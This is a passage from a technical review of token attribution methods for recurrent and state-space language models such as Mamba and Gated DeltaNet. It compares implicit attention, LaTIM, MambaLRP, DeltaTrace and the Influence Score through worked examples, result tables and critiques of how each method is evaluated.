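The same construction works for other recurrent models. Mamba-2 normalises the gated output, which adds one more diagonal matrix on the left. Google DeepMind's Griffin has a different recurrence but a similar convolution and gate. The version of RWKV that Zimerman and colleagues analyse divides by the sum of its weights, so the rows of its matrix sum to 1 before the gate is applied, as in a transformer. For RWKV, they leave out the mixing of each token's value with the previous token's. For all these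 models, they also omit biases and the linear layers that mix channels but not tokens.

To see which parts matter, the researchers removed one at a time from the matrices for a small vision Mamba and measured how well the resulting heatmaps covered the object in an image.

| Parts included | Pixel accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 79.60 |
| All but the SiLU | 79.32 |
| All but the gate | 75.11 |
| All but the convolution | 70.01 |
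| Recurrence only | 72.39 |

The convolution and gate both help, but their effects aren't additive. Including the gate and SiLU without the convolution gave a worse map than the recurrence alone. The test also scores a map higher for covering the object, which may not be what the model relied on. A convolution that smooths over neighbouring patches could therefore help more on this test than on text.

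### Splitting the block's output by token

H still gives a separate matrix for each channel. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, keep the channels together and split the block's whole output vector. Let v_(t,k) be the part of the recurrence's output at position t that comes from token k. The contribution of token k is

T_t(k) = W_out (z_t ⊙ v_(t,k))

where z_t is the gate, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and W_out is the output projection. Adding T_t(k) over all tokens up to t should give back the block's output. Since the projection is included, effects in different channels that cancel in the residual stream also cancel in the contribution, which the Influence Score can't show.

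Each contribution is a vector, and LaTIM offers three ways to turn it into a number. The simplest is to take the vector's length. ALTI measures how much closer the contribution brings the running sum to the full output, and scores it zero if it doesn't bring the sum closer. ALTI-Logit is the only one of the three that scores contributions to a particular word. It measures how far the contribution points towards the predicted word's embedding, then uses the mixing in earlier layers to carry the credit back to the original tokens.

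The term v_(t,k) is hard to split between tokens because the convolution adds up several neighbouring tokens before the SiLU. Applying the SiLU to each token separately and adding the results generally gives a different value. Suppose two neighbours contribute 1 each. The layer computes SiLU(2) = 1.76, but the separate values add up to 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46. If they contribute 1 and -1, the layer computes SiLU(0) = 0, but the separate values are 0.73 and -0.27, which add up to 0.46.

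Pitorro and Treviso looked for an additive function to replace the SiLU. They tried approximating it near zero with a straight line and with a parabola, but applying the SiLU to each token separately had the lowest error in every layer, so LaTIM does that by default. They also removed the activation from a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model and trained it further on about a billion tokens, replacing the SiLU gradually so the model could adapt. The table gives the average difference between the true layer output and the sum of the contributions, along with two measures on German-English translation. Alignment error is how far the scores depart from a reference matching of words between the two languages, and COMET is an automatic rating of the translations.

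| Activation | First third of layers | Middle third | Last third | COMET | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, original model | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 83.4 | 0.47 |
| SiLU, trained further | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 83.6 | 0.46 |
| ReLU | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 82.8 | 0.51 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 83.3 | 0.46 |

The error grows with depth, but these are absolute differences, so part of the growth may come from larger outputs in the later layers. Removing the activation eliminates the error with little loss of translation quality. The alignment error is the same as after further training with the SiLU, which suggests either that the approximation does little harm or that this test can't detect the harm. Retraining isn't much help to anyone who needs to explain an existing model, because the explanation would be of a different model.

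A simpler solution seems to be to treat the sigmoid as a fixed factor, as Zimerman and colleagues' matrix S does. This makes the split exact without retraining. With inputs of 1 and -1, the sigmoid of their sum is 0.5, so the tokens get 0.5 and -0.5, which add up to 0 as they should. The factor 0.5 depends on both tokens, which could be an objection, but LaTIM already treats the entries of M as fixed even though they also depend on other tokens.

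In an exact split, the contributions add up to the output, but removing a token doesn't necessarily change the output by that token's contribution. In the three-token example, token 3 contributes +1.00 to y_3, yet deleting it raises the output.

### Gradient times input

The backward methods begin with the target f, a single number such as a logit. The simplest of them multiplies each input by the derivative of f with respect to it:

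R(x_k) = x_k × ∂f/∂x_k

A token's score is the sum of the products over the entries of its embedding. The score can be positive or negative, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass.

If f is a weighted sum of the inputs with no constant term, these scores add up to f. For example, if f = 3x_1 - 2x_2, then x_1 gets 3x_1 and x_2 gets -2x_2. This property is called relevance conservation, and it means that the total score entering a layer from above should equal the total leaving it below. Mamba isn't a weighted sum of its inputs, and conservation fails badly. Suppose y_3 is the target in the three-token example and only A_3 depends on its token. Tokens 1 and 2 get 0.36 and 0.20. Token 3 has a slope of -0.40, so it gets -0.40, and the total is 0.16 instead of 1.56. The missing 1.40 comes from token 3's effect on A_3, which the derivative counts as if the output were proportional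 to it.

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) traced the failures to three places in the Mamba block and repaired each one. The method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that choose a rule for each type of layer so that relevance is conserved. The repairs leave the forward pass unchanged and only treat certain quantities as constants when computing the derivatives. Gradient times input then gives the scores.

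**The SiLU.** Write the activation as y = x σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. Multiplying its derivative by x gives

x × dy/dx = x σ(x) + x² σ'(x) = y + x² σ'(x)

The extra term is never negative. At x = 2, the output is 1.76 but the score is 2.18. At x = -2, the output is -0.24 but the score is 0.18, so the sign is wrong. MambaLRP treats σ(x) as a constant, which removes the extra term. The same step makes Zimerman and colleagues' matrix S linear.

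Treating A_t, B_t and C_t as constants turns the layer into an ordinary linear recurrence. Each state's relevance then splits between the previous state and the new token in proportion to their contributions. In the example, y_3 = 1.56 consists of 0.56 from the old state and 1.00 from token 3. The old state was 2.8, of which 1.8 came from token 1 and 1 from token 2, so the 0.56 splits into 0.36 and 0.20. The resulting token scores of 0.36, 0.20 and 1.00 equal the entries in the last row of the implicit attention matrix multiplied by the inputs 2, 1 and 1. The forward and backward calculations therefore agree exactly within one recurrence.

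**The gate.** The block multiplies the recurrence's output z_A by the gate z_B. After the other two repairs, both are proportional to the block's input as far as the derivatives are concerned. Write them as z_A = ax and z_B = bx, so that y = abx². Then

x × dy/dx = 2abx² = 2y

Gradient × input counts a product twice because it assigns the product's full value to each factor. If z_A = 3 and z_B = 2, the output is 6, but this method assigns 6 to z_A and another 6 to z_B. The doubling compounds over a stack of blocks, except for relevance that bypasses them along the residual stream. MambaLRP halves the gradient at the product, so each factor gets 3.

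MambaLRP splits relevance equally between content and gate at the block's output, but gives all of it to the content inside the recurrence. Halving restores conservation at the output gate because both factors are proportional to the input after the earlier repairs. It wouldn't work for the product A_t h_(t-1) inside the recurrence, because A_t is an exponential of the step size and passing half the relevance to it would only move the problem one step further back. Conservation permits this combination of rules but doesn't require it.

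The normalisation between blocks needs similar treatment, with its scale held constant. The biases in linear and convolution layers also absorb some relevance, which is not assigned to any token, so total relevance is only approximately conserved in a real model.

### How much each repair matters

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the rules on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences that the model classifies as positive or negative. They removed tokens once from most to least relevant and once from least to most, and tracked the logit of the predicted class. If the scores are good, the logit falls quickly in the first order and slowly in the second, so they measured the area between the two curves. The figures appear to come from the model with 130 million parameters.

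| Rules in use | Area between curves |
|---|---|
| All three | 1.978 |
| No rule for the SiLU | 1.943 |
| No rule for the gate | 1.721 |
| Gate treated as a constant | 1.577 |
| No rule for the recurrence | 0.577 |

Freezing the recurrence's parameters matters by far the most, and the measure falls by 71% without it. The SiLU rule makes little difference, even though the plain gradient can have the wrong sign at the SiLU.

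The two lower scores for the gate are more surprising, because treating the gate as a constant did worse than having no rule. A constant gate gives all the credit to the content and conserves relevance perfectly at that step, whereas having no rule counts everything twice. The same thing happened with an image model, where the measure was 3.592 with a constant gate and 4.022 with no rule. Conservation is therefore not enough to make a score faithful, because a rule can conserve the total and still distribute it wrongly. Here, ignoring the gate's own input seems to have been a worse mistake than exaggerating the total.

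Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also applied the method to generated text. They gave a model of the same size 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens, had it generate ten more tokens, and recorded the ten most relevant earlier tokens for each new one. Many were among the last few before the new token, but others came from throughout the document. In one example, the model completed an album's release date as 1972, and the scores highlighted earlier dates that supported this answer. A reader could edit those dates to test whether the model relied on them.

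### What frozen parameters hide

Implicit attention, LaTIM and MambaLRP all use the values of A_t, B_t and C_t that the model computed. If a token clears the state, earlier tokens correctly get lower scores, but these methods don't attribute the clearing to the token that caused it.

Suppose token 3 has x_3 = 0 in some channel. Its content adds nothing, so a frozen-parameter method scores it 0. If the token sets A_3 to 0.9, the output is 2.52, and if it sets A_3 to 0.2, the output is 0.56. The token determines most of the output in both cases, but its score stays at 0. Tokens that mark a new document or a change of topic are likely to act this way. In MambaLRP, the problem is limited to the recurrence, because the halving rule gives some credit to the output gate's input.

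The ablation shows that freezing selection gives much better scores than including it through ordinary derivatives. It doesn't show that selection can be ignored, because it didn't test other ways of including it, and ordinary derivatives describe selection poorly. For example, suppose a token raises the step size Δ_t from 0.1 to 3 in a channel where A_t = exp(-Δ_t). This lowers A_t from 0.90 to 0.05, a drop of 0.86, and nearly empties the state. But the exponential is almost flat at Δ_t = 3, so its slope there predicts a drop of only 0.14 over the same distance. This underestimate gets worse as a token clears the state more completely.

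### DeltaTrace and the comparison of two runs

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, replace the slope at a point with the change between two runs of the model. One run reads the original prompt. The other, the reference run, reads the same prompt with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-sequence token (EOS), which normally marks the end of a text. Both runs score the same stored response, so no new sampling takes place. The target F is the log-probability of that response, added up over its tokens, and the quantity to divide is

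ΔF = F(original) - F(reference)

For a function of one number, DeltaTrace uses the secant slope, which is the change in output between the runs divided by the change in input. In the step-size example, it would recover the full drop of 0.86. A backward pass combines these slopes from the response back to the embeddings. A token's score is the change in its embedding multiplied by the resulting slope, summed over the embedding's entries. The scores are signed and add up to ΔF, so their sums over a sentence or passage are also meaningful. Prompt tokens that are the same in both runs score 0.

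Products need a further rule because both factors can change at once. Gated DeltaNet contains several of them. In Liang and colleagues' notation, S_t is the memory, α_t the retention gate, β_t the write gate, and q_t, k_t and v_t the query, key and value. The layer computes

T_t = α_t S_(t-1)

u_t = β_t (v_t - T_t^T k_t)

S_t = T_t + k_t u_t^T

o_t = S_t^T q_t

This is the delta-rule update again, one step at a time. T_t^T k_t is what the decayed memory returns for the new key, and u_t is the correction the layer writes.

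There are two ways to divide the change in a product such as α_t S_(t-1). One multiplies the change in memory by the original gate and the change in gate by the reference memory:

ΔT_t = α_t(original) ΔS_(t-1) + S_(t-1)(reference) Δα_t

DeltaTrace splits a change between its sources in two ways, which differ only in that the original and reference runs swap roles. Both give exactly the same total. DeltaTrace carries each version through the whole sequence and averages the resulting slopes. It treats the write gate, β_t, the same way. For example, suppose the difference between value and lookup is 1 in the reference run and 2 in the original run, while β_t is 0.3 in the reference run and 0.8 in the original. The amount written then rises from 0.3 to 1.6, a change of 1.3. One version attributes 0.8 to the content and 0.5 to the gate, and the other attributes 0.3 and 1.0. On average, 0.55 goes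 to the content and 0.75 to the gate.

The slopes for both gates continue back to the token representations that set those gates. A token can get a positive score for preserving an earlier fact or a negative score for erasing it. The memory's slopes pass back from S_t to S_(t-1), so they reach tokens far back in the text.

The three-token example shows how this differs from freezing. The target is y_3, and replacing all three tokens with blanks that have x = 0 and A = 0.5 gives a reference output of 0.

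| | Original gates, reference state | Reference gates, original state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Token 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Token 3 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Total | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

The scores in the left column match those of the frozen-parameter methods because the reference state is empty, so changing a gate has no effect. In the middle column, token 3 gets 1.00 for its content and loses 0.84 for reducing A_3 from 0.5 to 0.2 while the state held 2.8. The average reflects both what token 3 added and what it suppressed.

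### Tests on a hybrid model

Liang and colleagues ran DeltaTrace on two models. Qwen3-8B uses only attention, so its results don't test the rules for recurrent memory. On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, they compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace. FlashTrace, another method from 2026, traces importance back from a whole response in repeated steps. The tests used 1,243 examples from 13 tasks, covering long-text retrieval, variable tracking, questions that combine several facts, and mathematics.

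Evidence recall measures how much of the annotated evidence appears among the highest-scoring tokens, which are limited to 10% to 30% of the text. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, it is the share of questions for which every supporting fact was found. The deletion score, RISE, replaces the highest-scoring tokens with EOS in 20 steps and measures the area under the response's score as it falls, so lower is better. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

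| Task | Recall, FlashTrace (%) | Recall, DeltaTrace (%) | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve 2 keys | 52.92 | 71.94 | 0.0982 | 0.0996 |
| Retrieve 8 keys | 10.72 | 14.63 | 0.3704 | 0.4028 |
| Retrieve 8 values of one key | 22.27 | 26.36 | 0.2508 | 0.2206 |
| Track a variable, 2 steps | 67.80 | 94.20 | 0.1514 | 0.1095 |
| HotpotQA | 58.33 | 95.83 | 0.2154 | 0.1470 |
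| Mathematics | n/a | n/a | 0.3777 | 0.2638 |

DeltaTrace had higher recall on all 11 tasks with annotated evidence and a better deletion score on 9 of 13 tasks. It also did better on 12 of 13 by MAS, a stricter deletion measure that takes into account how closely the sizes of the attribution scores match the fall in the response's score. The gap on HotpotQA was large, at 46 questions against 28, but the set has only 48. On the three tasks that ask for several keys, DeltaTrace found more of the evidence but did slightly worse on RISE, so scores that agree better with human annotations don't always agree better with the model's behaviour.

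These results are promising, but they don't isolate the effect of how DeltaTrace treats the gates. DeltaTrace also differs from FlashTrace in its target, its signed scores and its handling of attention, any of which could account for part of the gain. The natural comparison would be a version of DeltaTrace with α_t and β_t frozen, run on the same model.

DeltaTrace requires a moderate amount of computation, with two forward passes and one backward pass. Its additional memory grows in proportion to the length of the text. Liang and colleagues timed it only on Qwen3-8B, where it took 11.4 seconds to process 16 examples, compared with 12.2 seconds for FlashTrace.

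### What depends on the reference

A DeltaTrace score depends on the blank used to replace the token. If the blank in the three-token example has A = 0.9 instead of 0.5, with x still 0, the reference output remains 0 and the total remains 1.56, but the scores become 0.99, 0.55 and 0.02. Token 3 loses almost all its credit and token 1's more than doubles, although neither the prompt nor the model has changed. The scores shift because token 3 clears the state, which is a larger change relative to a blank that preserves most of the state than to one that clears half of it.

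This makes EOS a questionable choice for recurrent layers. During training, EOS often separates unrelated documents, so some layers may have learned to clear their memory at EOS. A reference run full of EOS tokens could then have unusually low retention, and ordinary tokens would get credit merely for not clearing the memory. Comparing α_t on EOS with its values on ordinary words, and repeating the attribution with another filler, could show whether this happens in Qwen3.5-9B.

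The choice of reference also affects the evaluation. The deletion tests replace tokens with EOS and end with the same fully masked prompt that DeltaTrace uses as its reference. DeltaTrace therefore divides up exactly the difference that the tests measure, while FlashTrace isn't designed to do this. The tests are reasonable if the question is what EOS masking does, but a test that deletes or substitutes words would be more independent.

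The number of tokens masked together also matters. In the example with A = 0.5, token 3 scores 0.58, but masking it alone changes the output by only 0.16. The score is token 3's share of the effect of masking all three tokens, whereas 0.16 is the effect of masking token 3 while the other two stay in place. To predict the effect of removing a single sentence, it's better to mask only that sentence and read ΔF directly.

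Methods that freeze the parameters also depend on a choice of reference. They define a token's contribution as the difference between its actual input to the recurrence and an input of zero, with everything else, including the gates, held at its value for the original text. No real prompt produces that combination, because changing the input would normally change the gates too. Using EOS as the reference gives a prompt the model can run, although a prompt made largely of EOS tokens is probably unlike anything in its training data.

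## Do the methods agree, and do they find the tokens that matter?

Attribution methods often agree on the obvious token but agree much less on the others. For a film review that called a scene "so disgusting", all six methods that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues displayed gave "disgusting" a positive score for the negative label. In the three-token example, the frozen-parameter methods rank token 3 first and the Influence Score ranks it last. DeltaTrace ranks token 3 first or last depending on which blank it uses as a reference.

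Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because their scores measure different things. Researchers test faithfulness by removing tokens and checking how the output changes, or by using a task where they already know which token holds the answer.

### Removing tokens in order of score

A deletion test, such as the SST-2 test of MambaLRP's rules, replaces tokens with a blank from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and measures the area between the two curves of the model's output. A random ranking gives about 0. A negative result means that the low-ranked tokens mattered more than the high-ranked ones.

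An insertion test restores tokens to a text of blanks. Restoring the top 30% of tokens produces exactly the same text as deleting the bottom 70%, so an insertion test and a deletion test with the same blank and the same steps give the same area. Insertion is therefore not independent evidence, which is why Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report only deletion.

In a recurrent layer, the choice of blank can reverse the result. The table gives the area between the curves with y_3 in the three-token example as the target, for blanks with x = 0 and either A = 0.5 or A = 0.9. Each removal counts as a third of the horizontal axis.

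| Method | Blank with A = 0.5 | Blank with A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen parameters | 0.10 | -0.35 |
| Influence Score | -0.10 | 0.65 |
| DeltaTrace, with the test's own blank as reference | 0.10 | 0.65 |

Whether the frozen-parameter ranking beats the Influence Score depends on the blank. With A = 0.9, replacing token 3 raises y_3 from 1.56 to 2.52 because nothing clears the state any more, so a ranking that puts token 3 first scores poorly. DeltaTrace gets the best possible result in both columns, but it has an advantage because it uses the test's blank.

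Masking with zeros doesn't avoid the problem, because Mamba adds a learned constant when it computes the step size. Even a position with an all-zero embedding therefore makes the first layer's state decay.

Deletion also produces text unlike anything in the training data. When half the tokens are blank, the logit may fall because the input is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. Comparing two removal orders reduces this problem because both texts have the same number of blanks at each step, but the blanks are in different positions. If a method ranks recent tokens highest, its first blanks fall just before the output, where Mamba is most sensitive.

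Repetition causes a different error. If a document gives a date twice, deleting just one mention may not change the model's output, so a correct high score for that mention looks like a mistake.

### Deletion results for Mamba language models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four classification datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), Medical BIOS (short biographies to sort into five medical occupations), SNLI (sentence pairs to label as entailment, contradiction or neutral) and Emotion (tweets that each express one of six emotions). The table shows the results for the largest model.

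| Method | SST-2 | Medical BIOS | SNLI | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.007 | -0.037 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | -0.043 | -1.434 | 0.083 | -1.533 |
| SmoothGrad | -0.675 | -1.908 | -0.747 | -4.228 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 4.314 |
| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.292 | 0.530 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 3.849 |
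| LRP without the Mamba rules | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 5.094 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 5.637 |

MambaLRP came first on every dataset at every model size. It beat the next best method by 47% on SNLI with the smallest model, but by only 4% on Emotion with the middle one. The comparison may have put attention rollout and Mamba-Attribution at a disadvantage, because no code existed for running them on these language models and the researchers had to write their own versions.

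The numbers are in units of each model's logits, so they are comparable only within a column. MambaLRP's result on SST-2 fell from 1.978 for the smallest model to 1.157 for the largest, but this doesn't mean that its explanations got worse, because the larger model's logits may move less when words are removed.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 30 noisy copies of the input, can do well on one model and worse than random on another. On SST-2 with the smallest model, it scored 1.377, ahead of Mamba-Attribution (1.190) and Integrated Gradients (0.857). At 1.4 billion parameters it scored -0.383, below the -0.106 of a random ranking. It also scored below random at 2.8 billion parameters, and on the other three datasets at both larger sizes.

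The paper notes that gradients tend to be noisier in deep models. Noise would explain a score near 0, but not one of -4.228. A score that far below random means the ranking contained a lot of information, but in the wrong order. Reversing it would have given +4.228 on Emotion, better than Mamba-Attribution. A systematic sign error therefore seems more likely, and plain gradients can have the wrong sign both at the SiLU and in the recurrence. Anyone who had validated SmoothGrad on the small model and then used it on a large one would have mistaken the least important tokens for the most important.

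### Looking for a known source

Tests with a known source don't need blanks, but they assume that the model used the token a person would use. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the experimenter hides one fact in a long irrelevant text and asks the model for it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences, at eleven depths in texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and asked a Mamba chat model with 2.8 billion parameters to state it. They checked whether the two tokens MambaLRP ranked most relevant included the passkey. They allowed two because the top token was usually the one just before the token being generated.

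They report that MambaLRP located the passkey accurately, which is good evidence that it can find a distant token. In their printed example, the passkey statement takes up about 17 tokens, so two tokens picked at random from a text of 2,048 would include part of it less than 2% of the time. A score that only reflected recency would also miss it at most depths. But they ran no other method on this test, so it doesn't show that MambaLRP is better than the alternatives.

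In one text in the experiment, the passkey was 6300 and the filler included the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300." The model answered correctly, but MambaLRP attributed the "300" in its answer to the room number. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the model reached the right answer from the wrong evidence. They may be right, but the scores would look the same if the model had used the passkey and MambaLRP had given the wrong token a high score. Changing the room number would help distinguish these explanations. If the model relied on it, the log-probability of "300" should drop, even if the answer stays the same.

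Pitorro and Treviso compared their scores with a pattern in the model's errors. They gave Mamba-2 models 1,000 texts with two passkeys each and asked for one of them. The model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 81.7% of the time when the requested key came first in the text, but only 43.6% when it came second. LaTIM's maps also showed more focus on the first key. This agreement is encouraging, although nobody has confirmed it by changing the text. The model favoured the earlier key here, so it is not safe to assume that the most recent tokens matter most in every task.

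Their copying test has a more detailed answer key. They trained models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator, so each copied token has one source. The source and its immediate neighbours count as correct. The table compares four methods on this task. AUC is the probability that a correct pair of tokens scores higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Recall is the share of correct pairs among the top k scores, where k is the number of correct pairs.

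| Method | AUC, Mamba-1 | Recall, Mamba-1 | AUC, Mamba-2 | Recall, Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.20 | n/a | n/a |
| LaTIM (vector length) | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| LaTIM (ALTI-Logit) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

MambaLRP's AUC of 0.40 is worse than chance, but its recall is close to that of implicit attention. If the test covers the 2,500 pairs of source and copied tokens, 148 of them are correct, and random scores would have a recall of about 0.06. MambaLRP's recall would then be more than three times that of random scores. Its AUC could still be low if some correct pairs had negative scores, because they would rank below the many irrelevant pairs with scores near zero. That can't be the whole explanation, because ALTI-Logit scores can be negative too.

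The answer key also doesn't count the separator as a correct token. The model would presumably not start copying without the separator, so a method that gave it a high score would be right about the model's behaviour but would still lose marks. The key only gives credit for finding the token that supplied the content, not the tokens that control the state. This favours methods that freeze the parameters, because they aren't penalised for leaving out that control.

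### Why translation changes the ranking

For translation, Pitorro and Treviso compared the scores with reference word alignments, which link words such as "support" and "unterstützen". An alignment error of 0.46 means that about 54% of the links match, if the method proposes as many links as the reference contains and every reference link counts as certain. These are the errors for a Mamba-1 model with 130 million parameters.

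| Method | Scores taken from | German-English, gold links | German-English, automatic links | French-English, automatic links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | whole model | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| LaTIM (ALTI-Logit) | whole model | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| LaTIM (vector length) | best layer | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| LaTIM (ALTI) | best layer | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Implicit attention | best layer | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
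| Mamba-Attribution | best layer | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

MambaLRP was far behind on copying, but here it beats the whole-model version of LaTIM in all three columns. It still loses to LaTIM's vector lengths, partly because the methods measure different things. A whole-model score reflects why the model preferred a word, and the evidence for that can come from words other than its translation. In one test sentence, the German "wäre" signals a hypothetical, which might well push the model towards "could" instead of "can". A method that credited "wäre" would then have found a real influence, but the alignment links "could" only to "könnten". A vector length measures how much one position contributes to another within a single layer, which is closer to what an alignment records.

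Picking the layer with the lowest error on the test sentences also gives a method an advantage, because it uses the answer key to tune the method. A user with a new prompt has no answer key. It would be fairer to choose the layer on one set of sentences, keep it fixed and measure the error on another.

LaTIM's lead over implicit attention and Mamba-Attribution is probably real, because those two methods were also scored at their best layer and their errors stayed at 0.73 or more. Only its lead over MambaLRP is in doubt. That lead also varies with the reference, from 0.04 with the gold links to 0.18 with links that the program AwesomeAlign produced for a different set of German sentences.

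Each method did best on the tests its own developers chose, so those results don't show which method is best. The deletion tests don't show this either, because they didn't include LaTIM.

### Evidence from vision models

The most careful recent comparison uses images. Kakati and Puhan tested MambaLIFT, their method for dividing up a logit difference. They fixed their settings on 1,000 images and ran the deletion test on another 1,000. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT beat MambaLRP on both VMamba models (4.16 to 3.88 on the smaller and 3.81 to 3.72 on the larger). When they used a blurred version of the image instead, its lead was almost zero. On the larger model, the 95% interval for the difference ran from -0.03 to 0.09.

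One setting in MambaLRP affected the results more than the choice between the two methods did. MambaLRP's rule for convolutions has a parameter that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. Raising it from 0 to 0.25 increased MambaLRP's result on the tuning images from 1.89 to 3.85. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found no clear benefit from this rule in language models, so the vision scores are a poor guide to how the two methods would compare on text.

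MambaLIFT's maps also depended heavily on the reference. With the convolution parameter at 0, maps that used the average colour as a reference had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with maps that used a strong blur. Yet both did well on the deletion test, scoring 2.05 and 2.76, where a random ranking scores about 0. A good deletion score therefore doesn't identify one map as the correct explanation, since maps that rank the pixels quite differently can both score well.

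Interventions on the model's mechanisms gave worse results. With noise images as references, MambaLIFT attributed 30% of the logit difference to the recurrent memory (what the state carried from one step to the next). But when Kakati and Puhan reset that memory to its reference values, the logit rose by 29% of the difference. The attribution had the wrong sign for predicting the effect of the reset, even though the shares added up almost exactly to the logit difference.

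Different measures can also give conflicting results for a single map. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP maps of a vision Mamba with recordings of where people looked. On natural images, the maps covered almost the same areas as the human gaze but had almost no correlation with its intensity. The comparison tested agreement with people, not faithfulness, but relying on one measure can mislead in both cases.

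### The missing test of the Influence Score

None of the work discussed so far tests whether the Influence Score is faithful on a language model. The MambaLRP and LaTIM experiments came before the score. Kakati and Puhan list its vision version among related methods but leave it out of their deletion tests, and the DeltaTrace experiments compare DeltaTrace only with FlashTrace.

The passkey task would be a demanding test of this score, because the score has no attribution target. Suppose a text contains two passkeys and ends with a question asking for one of them. Asking for the other key doesn't change A_t, B_t or C_t for any token of the passage, since the model reads the passage before the question. The passage tokens' scores can change only through what the question's tokens keep and read from the state. If asking for the other key changes the model's answer but not which key scores highest,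 the score can't be identifying the token behind the answer.

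## Can scores be compared between layers and between models?

The Influence Score measures all tokens within a single layer on the same scale. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, also compare average scores between layers and between models. They conclude that later layers contribute more and that influence grows with model size. The scores don't support either conclusion, because a score of 200 doesn't mean the same thing in every layer and model.

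### What a layer's influence can mean

A layer's influence can mean how strongly its state and outputs respond to its input. The Influence Score measures this, using only the layer's own recurrence. Influence can also mean how much the layer adds to the final logits. The residual stream is a running sum, so a logit splits into one term per layer if the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed. A third meaning is how much the model's output changes when the layer is altered or removed, which includes the effects of any resulting changes in later layers.

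The three scores can differ widely. Suppose layer 1 adds 0.5 to a logit, and layer 2 adds 1.0, computed entirely from layer 1's output. Removing layer 1 then lowers the logit by 1.5, three times its direct contribution. The Influence Score leaves out the output gate, so a layer can score highly and still add almost nothing to the logits.

### The layer experiment

Mabrok and Zafari had three Mamba models generate up to 30 tokens from prompts such as "The cat sat on the" and "The primary function of a CPU is to". They averaged the scores over the first, middle and last third of the layers. The smallest model has 24 layers and the other two have 64.

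| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third | Last third / first third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 19 | 75 | 217 | 11.4 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 43 | 190 | 283 | 6.7 |
| Mamba-2.8B-SlimPJ | 73 | 250 | 457 | 6.3 |

They interpret this to mean that the early layers act as simple encoders and the middle and late layers do the demanding processing. In Mamba-2.8B, the score rises 4.4-fold from the first third of the layers to the middle third, but only 1.5-fold from the middle third to the last. This doesn't fit their description of the growth as exponential-like, because an exponential would rise by the same factor at each step.

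The rise appears in all three models, so it is probably not noise. But it could just mean that the scores of later layers are in different units.

### Why raw scores have no common scale

In a Mamba layer, multiplying both C_t for every token and the bypass weight D by 10 makes the output ten times as large before the output projection. Dividing the output projection by 10 cancels this increase, so the layer adds the same values to the residual stream as before, and the model gives the same probabilities for every text. However, the layer's Influence Scores are now ten times as high. Multiplying B_t instead of C_t has the same effect.

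The table shows this for two layers that use the recurrence and inputs of the three-token example, with no bypass and an open gate.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 2, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_t | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Output projection | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mean Influence Score | 1.43 | 1.43 | 14.27 |
| Added to the residual stream at position 3 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

If the factor were 11.4 instead of 10, two layers doing identical work would reproduce the ratio for Mamba-130M. In Mamba-2, the projection hardly needs to change, because the normalisation of the gated output cancels the factor almost exactly.

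This argument shows only that the score can differ between layers for no functional reason, not that it did in the trained models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that scales do differ, reporting an activation variance of 2.0 for layers 0 to 18 of Mamba-130M and 11.66 for the last two layers. LaTIM's errors also grew with depth, which raised the same doubt about comparing layers.

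The score also depends on how long a layer retains information, and the errors in Mabrok and Zafari's printed algorithm distort this effect. Suppose A_t = exp(-Δ_t), the raw B and C vectors equal 1, and two layers have step sizes of 0.7 and 0.05, so their A_t values are about 0.50 and 0.95. For an early token in a long text, the printed algorithm gives 3.0 in the first layer and 21.5 in the second. But the second layer also writes less into its state per token, because the true B_t includes Δ_t. With Δ_t and the missing decay factor restored, the scores are 1.39 and 1.03. If the experiment used the algorithm as printed, much of the rise in scores with depth could be due to smaller step sizes in later layers.

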